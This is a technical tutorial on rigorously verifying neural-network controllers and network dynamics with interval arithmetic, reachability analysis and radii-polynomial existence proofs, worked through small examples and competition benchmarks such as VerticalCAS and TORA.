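# Computer validation of neural network dynamics as a way to verify controllers

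## Neural controllers as dynamical systems, and what computer validation means

Computer validation of neural network dynamics means using a computer to prove statements about how a system containing a neural network changes over time, with bounds on every rounding and approximation error. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. A dynamical system is one whose present state determines how the state changes next. It is usually written as a differential equation x' = f(x), where x is the state and x' is its rate of change. When a network steers a machine, the two form a dynamical system. The questions people ask about this system are usually easy to state, such as whether a car never gets too close to the one in front or whether an aircraft returns to level flight.

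### Plant, controller, closed loop

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive cruise control system used as a test problem in a yearly competition among verification tools. The plant, meaning the physical system under control, consists of two cars, and its state is the position, speed and acceleration of each. The controller is a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons. It takes in the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed, and it outputs an acceleration command c. The car needs a moment to respond, so its actual acceleration a obeys a' = -2a + 2c - 0.0001v², where the last term is air drag at speed v.

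The plant and controller form a closed loop. The network's command changes the speed and the distance, which change the network's next input. The network reads the state every 0.1 seconds and keeps its command constant in between, which is called sample-and-hold. Over five seconds, it issues 50 commands.

A trajectory is the path of the state over time from one starting state. The initial set is the collection of starting states that matter. Here, the lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road at about 32 metres per second, and the following car starts at 10 to 11 metres, moving at about 30 metres per second. The specification is the precise statement to be proved. Here, it says that when the lead car suddenly brakes, the distance between the cars must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, for five seconds. At the start, the required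 distance is roughly 52 metres and the actual gap is at least 79 metres. Proving the specification is difficult because it has to hold for every starting state in the initial set, and there are infinitely many.

### The running example

A much smaller closed loop shows most of the ideas with numbers that fit on a page. Its plant is x' = x + u, where x is a single number (the tilt of a balanced rod, say) and u is the command. With u = 0 any deviation from zero grows exponentially. The controller is one neuron, u = -2 tanh(x), where tanh is the S-shaped function that behaves like x near zero and levels off at 1 and -1. However large the tilt, the command therefore never exceeds 2 in size. Putting the controller into the plant gives the closed loop

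x' = x - 2 tanh(x).

As written, the command follows the state continuously, without sample-and-hold.

An equilibrium is a state at which x' = 0. One is x = 0, which is stable because tanh(x) is nearly x close to it, so the equation is nearly x' = -x and small deviations die out. The other two equilibria satisfy x = 2 tanh(x) and lie near 1.915 and -1.915. The right-hand side has a positive slope there, about 0.83, so small deviations grow and both equilibria are unstable. Every trajectory that starts strictly between them converges to 0. A trajectory that starts beyond either of them diverges, because the command has nearly reached its limit while the plant's own growth keeps increasing.

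That analysis took a few lines because the state is one number. Kuehn and Queirolo (2022), in *Computer Validation of Neural Network Dynamics*, point out that proofs by hand tend to fail even in very low dimensions unless the system has helpful structure, such as a clean separation between fast and slow motion. Trained networks rarely have such structure. The cruise controller already has six state variables in the plant and 100 neurons in the loop.

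### Networks that are dynamical systems by themselves

A network can also be a dynamical system with no plant attached. A recurrent network carries an internal state from step to step, and Kuehn and Queirolo study networks whose update has the form

x(t+1) = x(t) + e f(x(t)),

with e a small positive number. This is also the formula of Euler's method, the simplest way of approximating a differential equation: take the rate of change at the present state, pretend that it stays constant for a short time e, and move that far along a straight line. The network's updates are thus approximate steps along a solution of x' = f(x), and N updates cover a time of eN. A hundred updates with e = 0.05 correspond to five units of time.

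How small e has to be depends on f. In the running example, f(x) = x - 2 tanh(x), one update multiplies a small deviation from zero by about 1 - e. For e = 0.1 the factor is 0.9, and the state moves slowly towards 0, as it does in the differential equation. For e = 2.5 the factor is -1.5. Starting from 0.1, the state then overshoots zero by more each time, until it settles into alternating between about 0.584 and -0.584. The differential equation has no oscillations, so a theorem that rules them out for the equation would be false of this network. Queirolo accordingly says in *Walter Benjamin Fellowship Final Report* that the Euler reading holds "under certain conditions". A proof about x' = f(x) applies to the small-step limit of the network, and extending it to a network with a given e takes a further argument.

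### Why simulation is not proof

The usual way to check a controller is to simulate it many times. Simulations take little compute and are mostly right, but they cannot prove a claim about all starting states.

In the running example, starts more than 1.915 from 0 escape, so not every start between -1.92 and 1.92 returns to 0. The escaping starts make up only about 0.26 per cent of the initial set, however, and a test with 100 random starts has roughly a 77 per cent chance of missing them all. A finer grid narrows the gaps between tested points without closing them. In *INTLAB*, Rump compares grid evaluation with evaluation using bounds by seeking the minimum, over a square, of a standard test function with many dips. Evaluating the function at 10,000 grid points in each direction took 6.8 seconds and suggested a minimum of about -3.307, but a deeper dip could have lain between grid points.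 A single evaluation with bounds took 0.009 seconds and proved a looser bound that holds everywhere on the square, where the function never falls below -3.474.

Rounding is another source of error. A computer keeps a fixed number of digits, and people usually check whether this matters by repeating the calculation with more digits. Rump (2010), in a review of verification methods, presents a formula in two variables for which this check fails. An IBM mainframe evaluated it with about 8, 17 and 34 digits and got 1.1726 each time, but the true value is -0.8274. Some very large terms in the formula should cancel to -2, but they cancelled to 0 at all three precisions. Rump designed the formula to do this, and a cruise controller is unlikely to encounter anything like it by chance. Still, the example shows that agreement between precisions is evidence of an accurate result but doesn't prove it.

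Simulators also introduce step error, because they solve a discretised version of the differential equation that moves in small jumps, and this version can have different solutions from the original. The spurious oscillation at e = 2.5 is an example. Rump gives a subtler one, an equation for a heated metal band whose only nontrivial solution of the relevant kind is symmetric. On a grid of 64 by 32 cells, the discretised equation also has an asymmetric solution. Rump rigorously confirmed that this is a true solution of the discretised equation, so computing with more digits would not have removed it.

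### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic deals with these errors by computing with a lower and an upper bound in place of each number. The rules for adding and subtracting are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d],
[a, b] - [c, d] = [a - d, b - c].

If π lies in [3.14, 3.15] and Euler's number e lies in [2.71, 2.72], then π − e lies in [0.42, 0.44]. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. For an increasing function such as tanh, only the values at the two endpoints are needed.

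Here is the calculation for the running example, with x anywhere between 1 and 1.1. The value of 2 tanh(x) runs from 1.52318... to 1.60099..., so it lies in [1.523, 1.601]. Subtracting,

[1, 1.1] - [1.523, 1.601] = [-0.601, -0.423].

The result is negative throughout, which proves without simulation that x' is negative at all of the infinitely many states between 1 and 1.1, so they all move towards zero.

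The calculation rounded 1.52318 down and 1.60099 up. The guarantee depends on this outward rounding, which moves each lower bound down and each upper bound up so that the true value stays inside. Processors that follow the common floating-point standard, IEEE 754, can round in either direction. Errors can still enter before any arithmetic starts. A binary computer cannot store 0.8 exactly, and the nearest number it can store is slightly larger. Rump warns in the INTLAB paper that carelessly typing in the interval from 0.8 to 2 therefore produces one that does not contain 0.8. His toolbox, INTLAB, avoids this if the user enters the number as text, which it converts to safe bounds.

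An interval guaranteed to contain every true value can be wider than necessary. For x between 1 and 1.1, the true values of x' run only from about -0.523 to -0.501, so the computed interval is eight times too wide. This happens because x occurs twice in x - 2 tanh(x), and the subtraction rule treats the two occurrences as if they could vary independently. The extra width does no harm on a short interval, but for x between 0.5 and 1.5 the same calculation gives [-1.311, 0.576], which includes positive numbers even though x' is negative over the whole range.

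According to Queirolo, validating a computation also takes at least four times as long as running the plain version, and often much longer. In Rump's own timings for systems of linear equations, validation took 13 to 20 times as long for dense systems but was often faster than the plain computation for sparse ones.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

A validation tool returns one of three verdicts. *Verified* means the tool has proved that every trajectory starting in the initial set satisfies the specification. *Falsified* means it has found a counterexample, a trajectory that starts in the initial set and violates the specification. *Unknown* means it has done neither.

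A counterexample also needs proof, because rounding or step error could produce a simulated crash just as it could produce a simulated success. CORA, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, starts by simulating random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA recomputes it with rigorous bounds before reporting a falsification because, as Sasaki and colleagues write, "simulations are not sound".

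The calculation between 0.5 and 1.5 gave the third verdict, *unknown*, because the bounds were too loose to show that the claim was true. Rump (2010) describes this as normal in the field. A validation method uses a computer to check the assumptions of a theorem. If they hold, the conclusion is true, but if the check fails, the conclusion could still be either true or false, so *unknown* is not a mild form of *falsified*.

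Bounds of nonzero width can prove that a quantity is positive or negative, but in general they cannot prove that it is exactly zero, however long the computer runs. Claims that are only barely true need very tight bounds. At x = 1.915 in the running example, x' is about -0.000007, so that state still returns to 0, but three-decimal bounds like those above could not prove that x' is negative.

### Two traditions

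The methods come from two lines of research with different aims. Computer-assisted proof in dynamics establishes that a particular structure exists, such as an equilibrium, a periodic orbit, or a chaotic attractor. Its basic tool is interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which Teruo Sunaga set out in a 1956 master's thesis in Tokyo. Almost nobody read that thesis, and Ramon Moore's 1962 doctoral thesis made the idea popular.

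The best-known result concerns the equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a crude model of the atmosphere. Simulations had long suggested that nearly all their trajectories end up on a butterfly-shaped chaotic set, but no one could prove it, and Stephen Smale included the question in his list of problems for the twenty-first century. Tucker (2002) proved it in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*. His programs used Euler's method with rigorous error bounds to track small rectangles of starting states along the flow, and split any rectangle that grew too large. Near the origin, where the motion becomes too slow for the computation, he used a separate mathematical analysis. Such a proof depends on the software being correct, and Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, later certified Tucker's computations with an algorithm formally verified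 in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

Much of this work uses two software libraries. Rump began INTLAB in 1998, and it now has several thousand users in more than 50 countries. Kuehn and Queirolo used it to apply computer-assisted proofs to recurrent networks. Marian Mrozek started CAPD (Computer Assisted Proofs in Dynamics) in the early 1990s for a proof of chaos in the Lorenz equations. Kapela, Mrozek and colleagues (2020) write in *CAPD::DynSys* that the library is meant to close the "huge gap" between what simulations show and what anyone can prove.

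Reachability analysis, the other tradition, bounds whole sets of trajectories. Althoff, Frehse and Girard define it in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* as computing the states that a system can reach from all initial states and for all admissible inputs and parameters. The exact reachable set is seldom computable, so tools compute an enclosure, a larger set guaranteed to contain it. If the enclosure contains no forbidden states, no trajectory can reach one. The article *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* traces the field to the early 1990s, when computer scientists and control engineers began the formal study of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. The competition that includes the cruise-control problem has had a category for neural controllers for eight editions.

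On the running example, a reachability tool might prove that every trajectory starting between -1.5 and 1.5 is within 0.1 of zero after five units of time, but not what happens afterwards. A computer-assisted existence proof might establish that exactly one equilibrium lies in a tiny interval around 1.915, without showing where a trajectory starting at 1.5 goes. The underlying methods still overlap considerably. JuliaReach, another of the competition's tools, analyses the plant with interval arithmetic and polynomial approximations, and Kapela and colleagues list reachable sets for control and robotics among the applications of CAPD.

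## Deciding exactly what is to be proved

Most claims about a machine with a neural controller are of three kinds: that something exists, that something happens or never happens within a time limit, or that something holds forever. These kinds differ in their quantifiers ("there is" and "for every"), which determine what an operator learns from a proof.

### Three kinds of claim

An existence claim about an equilibrium has the form

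there is a state x* within distance r of the computed state such that f(x*) = 0.

In the running example, x' = x - 2 tanh(x), an existence claim could place an equilibrium within 0.001 of 1.915. An operator learns from this where the system could rest, but not whether it would return there after a push. In this case it would not, because the equilibrium is unstable. For a periodic orbit, the claim locates a closed curve instead of a single state. Existence claims can also reveal problems, since proving that one oscillation exists refutes the claim that every trajectory settles down.

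Claims with a time limit T cover every start in an initial set. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, distinguish two properties:

avoid: for every start and every time up to T, the state is outside the unsafe set;
reach: for every start there is a time up to T at which the state is in the goal set.

The cruise controller's specification is an avoid claim. Such a claim is directly useful to an operator, but it covers nothing after time T. In the running example, a tool could verify that every trajectory starting between 0 and 1.92 stays below 2 for three time units. But the trajectory from 1.92 passes 2 after about 3.4 units and stays above it.

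A reach claim requires only that each trajectory visit the goal set at some time up to T. With starts between 0.5 and 1.5 and a goal set from 0.4 to 0.6, the claim is true for T = 5, because every trajectory passes through the goal on its way to 0, though none stays there. The trajectories are never all in the goal together, because the one from 0.5 leaves after about 0.26 time units and the one from 1.5 arrives only after about 1.94. Akinwande and colleagues prove a reach claim by showing that the whole enclosure lies in the goal set at a single step, so their test would fail here even though the claim is true.

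Reaching a range and staying in it are easy to confuse in practice. For a quadrotor in the 2026 competition, Sasaki and colleagues describe the aim as bringing the altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and keeping it there, but they do not specify the time from which it must stay. Akinwande and colleagues encode last year's version of the problem as only reaching the range, which a quadrotor would satisfy even if it just passed through on its way up.

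Claims for all time have two common forms, for a region R:

invariance: for every start in R and every later time, the state is in R;
convergence: for every start in R, the state approaches x* as time goes on.

Both invariance and convergence hold in the running example for R from -1.9 to 1.9, with x* = 0. Invariance means that the machine never leaves the region, though it may oscillate inside it forever. Convergence rules out such oscillations but doesn't limit how long the machine takes to get close to x*. A trajectory that starts at exactly 1.915 converges to 0, but it takes more than 11 time units just to fall to 1.8. In systems with several state variables, a trajectory can also make a large excursion before it converges, so an operator who must keep the state within limits on the way also needs an avoid claim.

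### Collision avoidance and the pilot's choices

A claim can have quantifiers besides those for the start and the time. VerticalCAS is a set of nine small neural networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, approaches. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) introduces it as a notional example based loosely on an early prototype of ACAS X, the collision avoidance system under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration. Networks are attractive here because they need about a thousandth of the storage of the lookup table they replace, according to *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021).

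Once a second, one of the networks takes in the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time left until the two aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. It scores nine advisories, and the pilot receives the one with the highest score. The pilot has some freedom in how to follow it. After "do not descend", for instance, the pilot can accelerate upward at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3 (about 8.1, 9.4 or 10.7 feet per second squared), where g is the acceleration of gravity.

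At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below, the aircraft is descending at one of four rates, and 25 seconds remain. The specification requires the vertical separation to exceed 100 feet at each of the next ten whole seconds, "for all possible choices of acceleration by the pilot". The organisers let tools that cannot handle all choices efficiently fix one instead. CORA and CROWN-Reach ran the problem once with a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration and once with a pilot who always picks the worst, which brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. JuliaReach ran only the middle choice. The tools gave the same verdict whenever they ran the same case, and the last column follows logically from their verdicts.

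| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Always middle | Always worst | All choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| -19.5 | verified | verified | not settled |
| -22.5 | verified | falsified | false |
| -25.5 | falsified | falsified | false |
| -28.5 | falsified | falsified | false |

Whether the specification holds at -22.5 can depend on the pilot. Suppose that the intruder starts 129 feet below and that the network keeps issuing an advisory with the three upward accelerations above. Under a constant acceleration a, the separation after k seconds is 129 - 22.5k + ak²/2. At the middle acceleration, the separation falls to 102.8 feet after two seconds and then grows. At the weakest, it falls to 97.7 feet after three seconds, which violates the specification.

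The middle pilot makes one sequence of choices out of as many as 3¹⁰ = 59,049, so a proof about that pilot does not cover the other sequences. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes the probability model behind VerticalCAS, in which the middle acceleration has a probability of 0.5 and each extreme 0.25. Stopping the descent from -22.5 at the middle acceleration takes three decisions, and the probability of three middle choices in a row is one in eight under this model.

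The worst-choice pilot is more informative, because a single violation disproves the property, which must hold for every permitted sequence of accelerations. A pass does not prove it, since the pilot chooses only what is worst for the next second, and the next advisory depends on the state that results. A stronger pull-up now could make the encounter look safe enough for the network to withdraw its advisory too early, leaving a smaller separation in the end. The first row of the table therefore remains open. To settle it, a tool would have to follow every permitted sequence or enclose all the permitted accelerations together.

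At -25.5, no network could satisfy the specification with the intruder 129 feet below, because even two seconds of the strongest permitted pull-up leave a separation of only 99.5 feet.

A verified or falsified verdict also doesn't settle whether the aircraft nearly collide. A near mid-air collision is a simultaneous loss of separation to less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, but the specification tests only the vertical distance and stops when 15 of the 25 seconds are left. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) removes the cut-off by analysing vertical collision avoidance over an infinite time horizon. Real pilots also go beyond the three permitted accelerations. As *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* points out, a pilot may respond late or already be accelerating in the opposite direction.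 Even a proof for all 59,049 sequences would not cover these cases.

### Sampled or continuous feedback

In the second case, a neural network drives an inverted pendulum back towards upright. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1.0 and 1.175 radians, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. From 0.5 to 1 second, the angle must lie between 0 and 1. The specification assumes sample-and-hold with a period of 0.05 seconds.

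CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verify this specification, but immrax falsifies it. immrax can currently model only a controller that acts continuously, and with continuous feedback the trajectory from the upper corner of the initial set, 1.175 radians and 0.2, has not entered the safe range by 0.5 seconds. The results are compatible because they concern two different closed loops with the same plant and network.

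Which loop applies depends on the hardware, and a digital controller normally samples. Holding a command for 0.05 seconds resembles a delay of about half that time, and a delay often weakens damping, so the pendulum plausibly swings back sooner with sample-and-hold. If an engineer later installed a faster processor and shortened the sampling period, the machine would behave more like the loop that fails, and the proof would no longer apply because it covers only a period of 0.05 seconds.

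Sasaki and colleagues name attitude control, in which a network turns a rigid body, as the other problem where immrax's interpretation of the feedback visibly changes the outcome. They report it as falsified by immrax in their results table but as verified by immrax in their text, so this example is weaker evidence.

### Continuous time or Euler steps

TORA is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside it, and the network controls the weight. The position x1 and velocity x2 of the cart obey

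x1' = x2,  x2' = -x1 + 0.1 sin(x3),

where x3 is the angle of the weight. The network's command only changes how fast the weight turns. For two of its controllers, one with sigmoid and one with tanh output, the specification is a reach claim: from x1 near -0.76 and x2 near -0.44, the cart must get to a position between -0.1 and 0.2 with a velocity between -0.9 and -0.6 within five seconds. All four tools verify both controllers in continuous time, immrax with continuous feedback and the others with sample-and-hold.

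The competition also defines discrete-time versions of its problems, using Euler's method. Akinwande and colleagues used these to test their verification algorithm, CLIPPER, and they list both TORA specifications as false. Their appendix gives a step of 0.5 seconds, equal to the control period, so ten steps cover the five seconds.

Their evidence is modest. They sampled starting states and looked for a trajectory that is outside the goal at every step, which in their wording "suggests" that the reach property fails. For TORA, however, a calculation by hand settles the matter. Ignoring the weight for a moment, one Euler step replaces x1 by x1 + 0.5 x2 and x2 by x2 - 0.5 x1. Squaring and adding gives

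(x1 + 0.5 x2)² + (x2 - 0.5 x1)² = 1.25 (x1² + x2²).

In the differential equation without the weight, x1² + x2² stays constant, as it should for a frictionless spring. The Euler version multiplies it by 1.25 at every step, which amounts to adding energy. The distance from the origin, the square root of that sum, starts at 0.864 or more and grows by a factor of 1.118 per step, and the weight can reduce it by at most 0.05 per step. After one step, the cart's position is still below -0.96, far outside the goal. After two steps, the distance is at least 0.97, while the farthest corner of the goal set is 0.922 from the origin, and the distance keeps growing from then on. This argument doesn't depend on the command, so no controller could reach the goal in the Euler version.

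A finer step largely removes the effect. Without the weight, x1² + x2² grows by about 5 per cent over five seconds at a step of 0.01 seconds, compared with a factor of 9.3 at 0.5 seconds. The finding is therefore strong evidence against using a 0.5-second step for this plant, but not against the two controllers.

Akinwande and colleagues list the single pendulum specification as false under Euler steps too, even though the step is only 0.05 seconds. The likely reason is its narrow margin, since an Euler error that breaks this specification might not break a looser one. For example, a pendulum that starts at 1.175 with an angular velocity of 0.2 can reach exactly 1 after 0.5 seconds under constant angular acceleration. With the same acceleration, ten Euler steps end at 1.0275, which is outside the safe range.

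Discretisation can also add behaviour that the true system lacks, as it did in the running example with a step of 2.5. This can happen even with methods more accurate than Euler's. Rychlik (2026), in *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof in Analysis*, studies a pair of differential equations whose solutions from the starting state (1, 1) decay to zero, one component much faster than the other. He integrates them with Heun's method, which averages the rate of change at the beginning of a step and at a predicted end, and is normally more accurate than Euler's. With a step of 0.1, a small deviation in the fast component should shrink to about a twentieth of its size at each step, but Heun's method multiplies it by 2.5. The growth stops at larger values, and the computed solution eventually cycles for ever through about 4.61, 7.21, 3.97 and 6.97.

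Rychlik sets out to prove this with interval arithmetic. His program covers a square around (1, 1) with small boxes, almost 10,000 at the peak, and follows them for seven steps, until each has come close to the cycle. The printed proof has a gap. Rychlik claims in his theorem that all the boxes come within 0.1 of the cycle, but the program accepts boxes within 1.3 and tests only their midpoints. The theorem's second claim, that no trajectory leaves the 0.1 neighbourhood, is false as written. The value 7.31 lies within 0.1 of the cycle and goes to about 3.69 in one step, which is 0.27 from the nearest of the cycle's four values.

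The cycle doesn't depend on that program. The slopes of the one-step formula at the cycle's four points multiply to about 0.46, so a small deviation shrinks by more than half each time around, and the slow component also decays. Heun's method therefore has an attractor here that the differential equations don't. In this example, a step below 1/15 would restore the decay near zero.

### A checklist for writing a specification

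- Write out the plant's equations with units and signs. Sasaki and colleagues print VerticalCAS's target climb rates as 1,500 and 2,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound and presumably means feet per minute. Their update rule also adds a second to the remaining time at each step, where Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*, correctly subtract one.
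- Include any scaling of the network's inputs and outputs. For TORA's sigmoid controller, Sasaki and colleagues multiply the output by 11, but Akinwande and colleagues multiply it by 22 and subtract 11. Applied to a sigmoid output, which is always positive, the first rule could never push the weight backwards.
- Give the sampling period and what the command does between samples.
- Decide whether time is continuous. If it moves in steps, name the integration method and the step size, and decide whether the claim must also hold between steps. In the middle-pilot calculation above, the separation is 102.8 feet at the closest whole second but 102.0 feet shortly afterwards.
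- Attach "for every" or "there is" to each quantity that can vary, and state whether it can change during a run. A unicycle problem in the competition includes a small error in the acceleration, for which the description gives only a range. JuliaReach treats it as an unknown constant, which covers fewer cases than an error that changes from moment to moment.
- Fix when the time window opens and closes, and whether the state must reach the goal once or remain there. Temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about time, forces the writer to make these decisions. Khandait (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026*, describes a sister category of the competition, devoted to finding counterexamples, that uses it for all its requirements.
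- Check by hand that some controller could satisfy the claim from every start.
- Keep the initial set next to the verdict. CORA's result for balancing a pole on a cart counts as verified, but for an initial set shrunk to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions. That is less than 3 per cent of the original volume.

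## Proving that an equilibrium exists near a computed one

A computer usually looks for an equilibrium with Newton's method. Starting from a guess, the method replaces the function by its tangent, moves to the tangent's zero and repeats until it reaches a state where x' is tiny. A tiny x' doesn't prove that an equilibrium is nearby. For instance, the function x² + 0.000001 is tiny at x = 0 but has no real zero.

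The radii polynomial method is an a posteriori way to prove that an equilibrium exists near a computed one. The computer first finds an approximate solution, without error bounds, and then proves that a true solution lies within a stated distance of it.

### The steps

1. Write the object as a zero of a function F. For an equilibrium of x' = f(x), F is f itself.
2. Compute an approximate zero x̄ in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.
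3. Compute A, a numerical inverse of the derivative DF(x̄). With one state variable, A is a number close to 1/F'(x̄). With n state variables, DF is the n by n matrix of partial derivatives (the Jacobian), and A is a matrix too. A can be inexact.
4. Define T(x) = x - A F(x), which is a Newton step with a fixed slope. If A is invertible, T(x) = x exactly when F(x) = 0.
5. Choose a radius R and compute three upper bounds with interval arithmetic. Y bounds the size of A F(x̄), Z1 bounds the size of I - A DF(x̄), where I is the identity matrix, and Z2 bounds the size of A D²F(x) for every x within R of x̄, where D²F is the second derivative.
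6. Look for a radius r, no larger than R, at which the radii polynomial is negative:

p(r) = Y + Z1 r + Z2 r² - r < 0.

If such an r exists, F has exactly one zero within r of x̄. Y measures how good the guess x̄ is, Z1 measures how good A is as an inverse, and Z2 measures how quickly the derivative changes away from x̄.

The proof shows that T is a contraction, a map that brings any two states closer together. The derivative of T is I - A DF(x). Its size is at most Z1 at x̄ and at most Z1 + Z2 r anywhere within r of x̄, so T multiplies distances inside that ball by at most Z1 + Z2 r. Dividing p(r) < 0 by r shows that this factor is below 1. T also maps the ball into itself. It moves the centre by at most Y, and the image of any other state in the ball lies within (Z1 + Z2 r) r of the centre's image. These distances add up to less than r. Applying T repeatedly therefore shrinks the ball towards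 a single state that T leaves in place. T can't leave two states in the ball in place, because it would have to bring them closer together without moving either.

That state satisfies A F(x) = 0, and F(x) = 0 follows if A is invertible. Kuehn and Queirolo assume separately that A is invertible. Hénot and Takayasu (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems*, point out that this assumption is unnecessary in finitely many dimensions, since A DF(x) is invertible whenever it differs from the identity by less than 1 in norm, so A is too.

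Kuehn and Queirolo also misstate the theorem in their main text, where Y bounds the size of T(x̄). The proof needs Y to bound the distance from x̄ to T(x̄), which is the size of A F(x̄), and their appendix states this correctly. The main-text version is false. Take F(x) = x, whose only zero is 0, with the guess x̄ = 5 and A = 1. Then T(x) = 0 for every x, all three printed bounds are zero, and p(r) = -r is negative for every positive r. The theorem would therefore imply that there is a zero arbitrarily close to 5. With the correct bound, Y = 5, a ball around 5 passes the test only if it reaches 0.

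### The running example

In the running example, F(x) = x - 2 tanh(x), with derivatives F'(x) = 2 tanh²(x) - 1 and F''(x) = 4 tanh(x)(1 - tanh²(x)). We take the guess x̄ = 1.92, with A = 1.2 and R = 0.1. For x between 1.82 and 2.02, tanh(x) lies between 0.9488 and 0.9655, so 1 - tanh²(x) is at most 0.0998.

| Bound | Calculation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 1.2 × F(1.92) = 1.2 × 0.004165... | 0.0050 |
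| Z1 | size of 1 - 1.2 × 0.8352... | 0.0023 |
| Z2 | 1.2 × 4 × 0.9655 × 0.0998 | 0.463 |

At r = 0.00503 the first three terms of the polynomial add up to about 0.005023, which is less than r. The true equilibrium therefore lies between 1.9149 and 1.9251. The same calculation with a better guess, 1.915, gives a smaller radius of about 0.000008.

The polynomial has two positive roots, here about 0.00502 and 2.15. *A Framework for the Numerical Computation and a Posteriori Verification* (2016) notes that every radius between the roots gives a valid ball as long as the bounds hold there. Small radii locate the equilibrium more precisely, while larger ones rule out other equilibria over a wider range. With r = 0.1, no other equilibrium lies between 1.82 and 2.02. The radius cannot exceed R, however, because Z2 is a bound only up to R. A radius of 2.1 would imply exactly one equilibrium between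 -0.18 and 4.02, but 0 is also an equilibrium.

### The edge of the region of attraction

The position of this equilibrium matters because it marks the largest tilt from which the controller can recover. *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (2026) contains a short proof by hand that y = tanh(ay) has exactly two nonzero solutions when a is greater than 1. Setting a = 2 and y = x/2 in this result shows that the running example has exactly three equilibria, including the one at x = 0.

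Trajectories that start between the two outer equilibria return to 0 and those that start beyond them escape, so the region of attraction of 0 ends exactly at these equilibria. Given the enclosure, this means the controller recovers from every tilt up to 1.9149 and from none of 1.9251 or more. The outcome is undetermined only in a strip about 0.01 wide on each side, which the tighter calculation at 1.915 narrows to less than 0.00002.

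With two or more state variables, the edge is a curve or surface, and an unstable equilibrium is at most one point on it. Often the edge is the stable manifold of such an equilibrium, which is the set of states that flow into it. Hénot and Takayasu validate a piece of a stable manifold with the same four ingredients (F, an approximate zero, A and the bounds), but the unknowns are the coefficients of a power series.

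### Several state variables and uncertain parameters

Hénot and Takayasu's tutorial works through an equilibrium of the Shimizu–Morioka system, three differential equations with a butterfly-shaped chaotic set like the Lorenz system's. The equilibrium has a formula, (√0.45, 0, 1), which they treat as unknown. Newton's method, started from (1, 0, 1), gives 0.6708203932499369 for the first coordinate. The interval calculation then proves that the errors in the three coordinates add up to less than 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Their software marks a result as not guaranteed if an ordinary floating-point number enters the interval calculation without being explicitly declared, which guards against typing mistakes of the kind Rump warns about.

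They also merge Z1 and Z2 into a single bound Z on the size of I - A DF(x) over the whole ball of radius R. The check becomes Z < 1 and Y/(1 - Z) ≤ r ≤ R. This needs no second derivative, but in the running example it gives a slightly larger radius, about 0.0052. They choose R as ten times Y, so their proof excludes other equilibria only within 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the computed one. The inverse matrix they print implies that Z is roughly 3.5R, so the check would also pass with R = 0.2, which would exclude other equilibria from a far larger ball.

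In several dimensions, the proof also requires a choice of how to measure size. Lessard and Pugliese (2024), in *Cusp bifurcations*, use the largest absolute value among a vector's coordinates. The ball is then a cube, r bounds the error in each coordinate separately, and the size of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. They apply the method to parameter settings at which equilibria merge in a particular way. For a predator-prey model, they prove that one such parameter value is 2.80236..., with an error below 10⁻¹³. An earlier numerical study had reported 2.7983226350, which is wrong from the first decimal place on.

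Physical parameters are rarely known exactly, and intervals can cover this uncertainty too. Suppose the gain of the running controller, nominally 2, lies between 1.99 and 2.01. At 1.92 with A = 1.2, Y rises to 0.0165 and the other bounds barely change, so r = 0.017 passes. Every controller with a gain in this range therefore has exactly one equilibrium within 0.017 of 1.92. For wider ranges, a single ball becomes too crude. *Determination of stable branches of relative equilibria of the N-vortex problem* (2023) instead draws a straight line between approximate equilibria at two neighbouring parameter values and proves that T is a contraction around every point of the line. Repeating this gives a branch of equilibria.

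### Validated eigenvalues

Stability needs a separate proof. In the running example, F' lies between 0.833 and 0.837 over the whole enclosure, so the equilibrium is unstable. With several state variables, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian take the place of F'. If all of them have negative real parts, trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium converge to it, and if any has a positive real part, the equilibrium is unstable. The equilibrium's exact position is uncertain, so the entries of the Jacobian are intervals, and the proof has to cover every matrix whose entries lie in those intervals.

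One approach treats an eigenvalue λ and its eigenvector v as the unknowns of another zero-finding problem, Jv - λv = 0, where J is the Jacobian. Any multiple of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector, so Castelli and Lessard (2011), in *A method to rigorously enclose eigendecompositions of interval matrices*, fix the largest component of v to isolate the solution. They then apply radii polynomials, but note that this necessarily fails when two eigenvalues are equal or nearly equal, even if both are safely negative.

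Lessard and Pugliese enclose all the eigenvalues at once. They use approximate eigenvectors to transform the Jacobian into an almost diagonal matrix with the same eigenvalues. By Gershgorin's theorem, every eigenvalue lies in one of n discs in the complex plane. Each disc is centred on a diagonal entry, and its radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. If all the discs lie to the left of the imaginary axis, the equilibrium is stable, even if they overlap.

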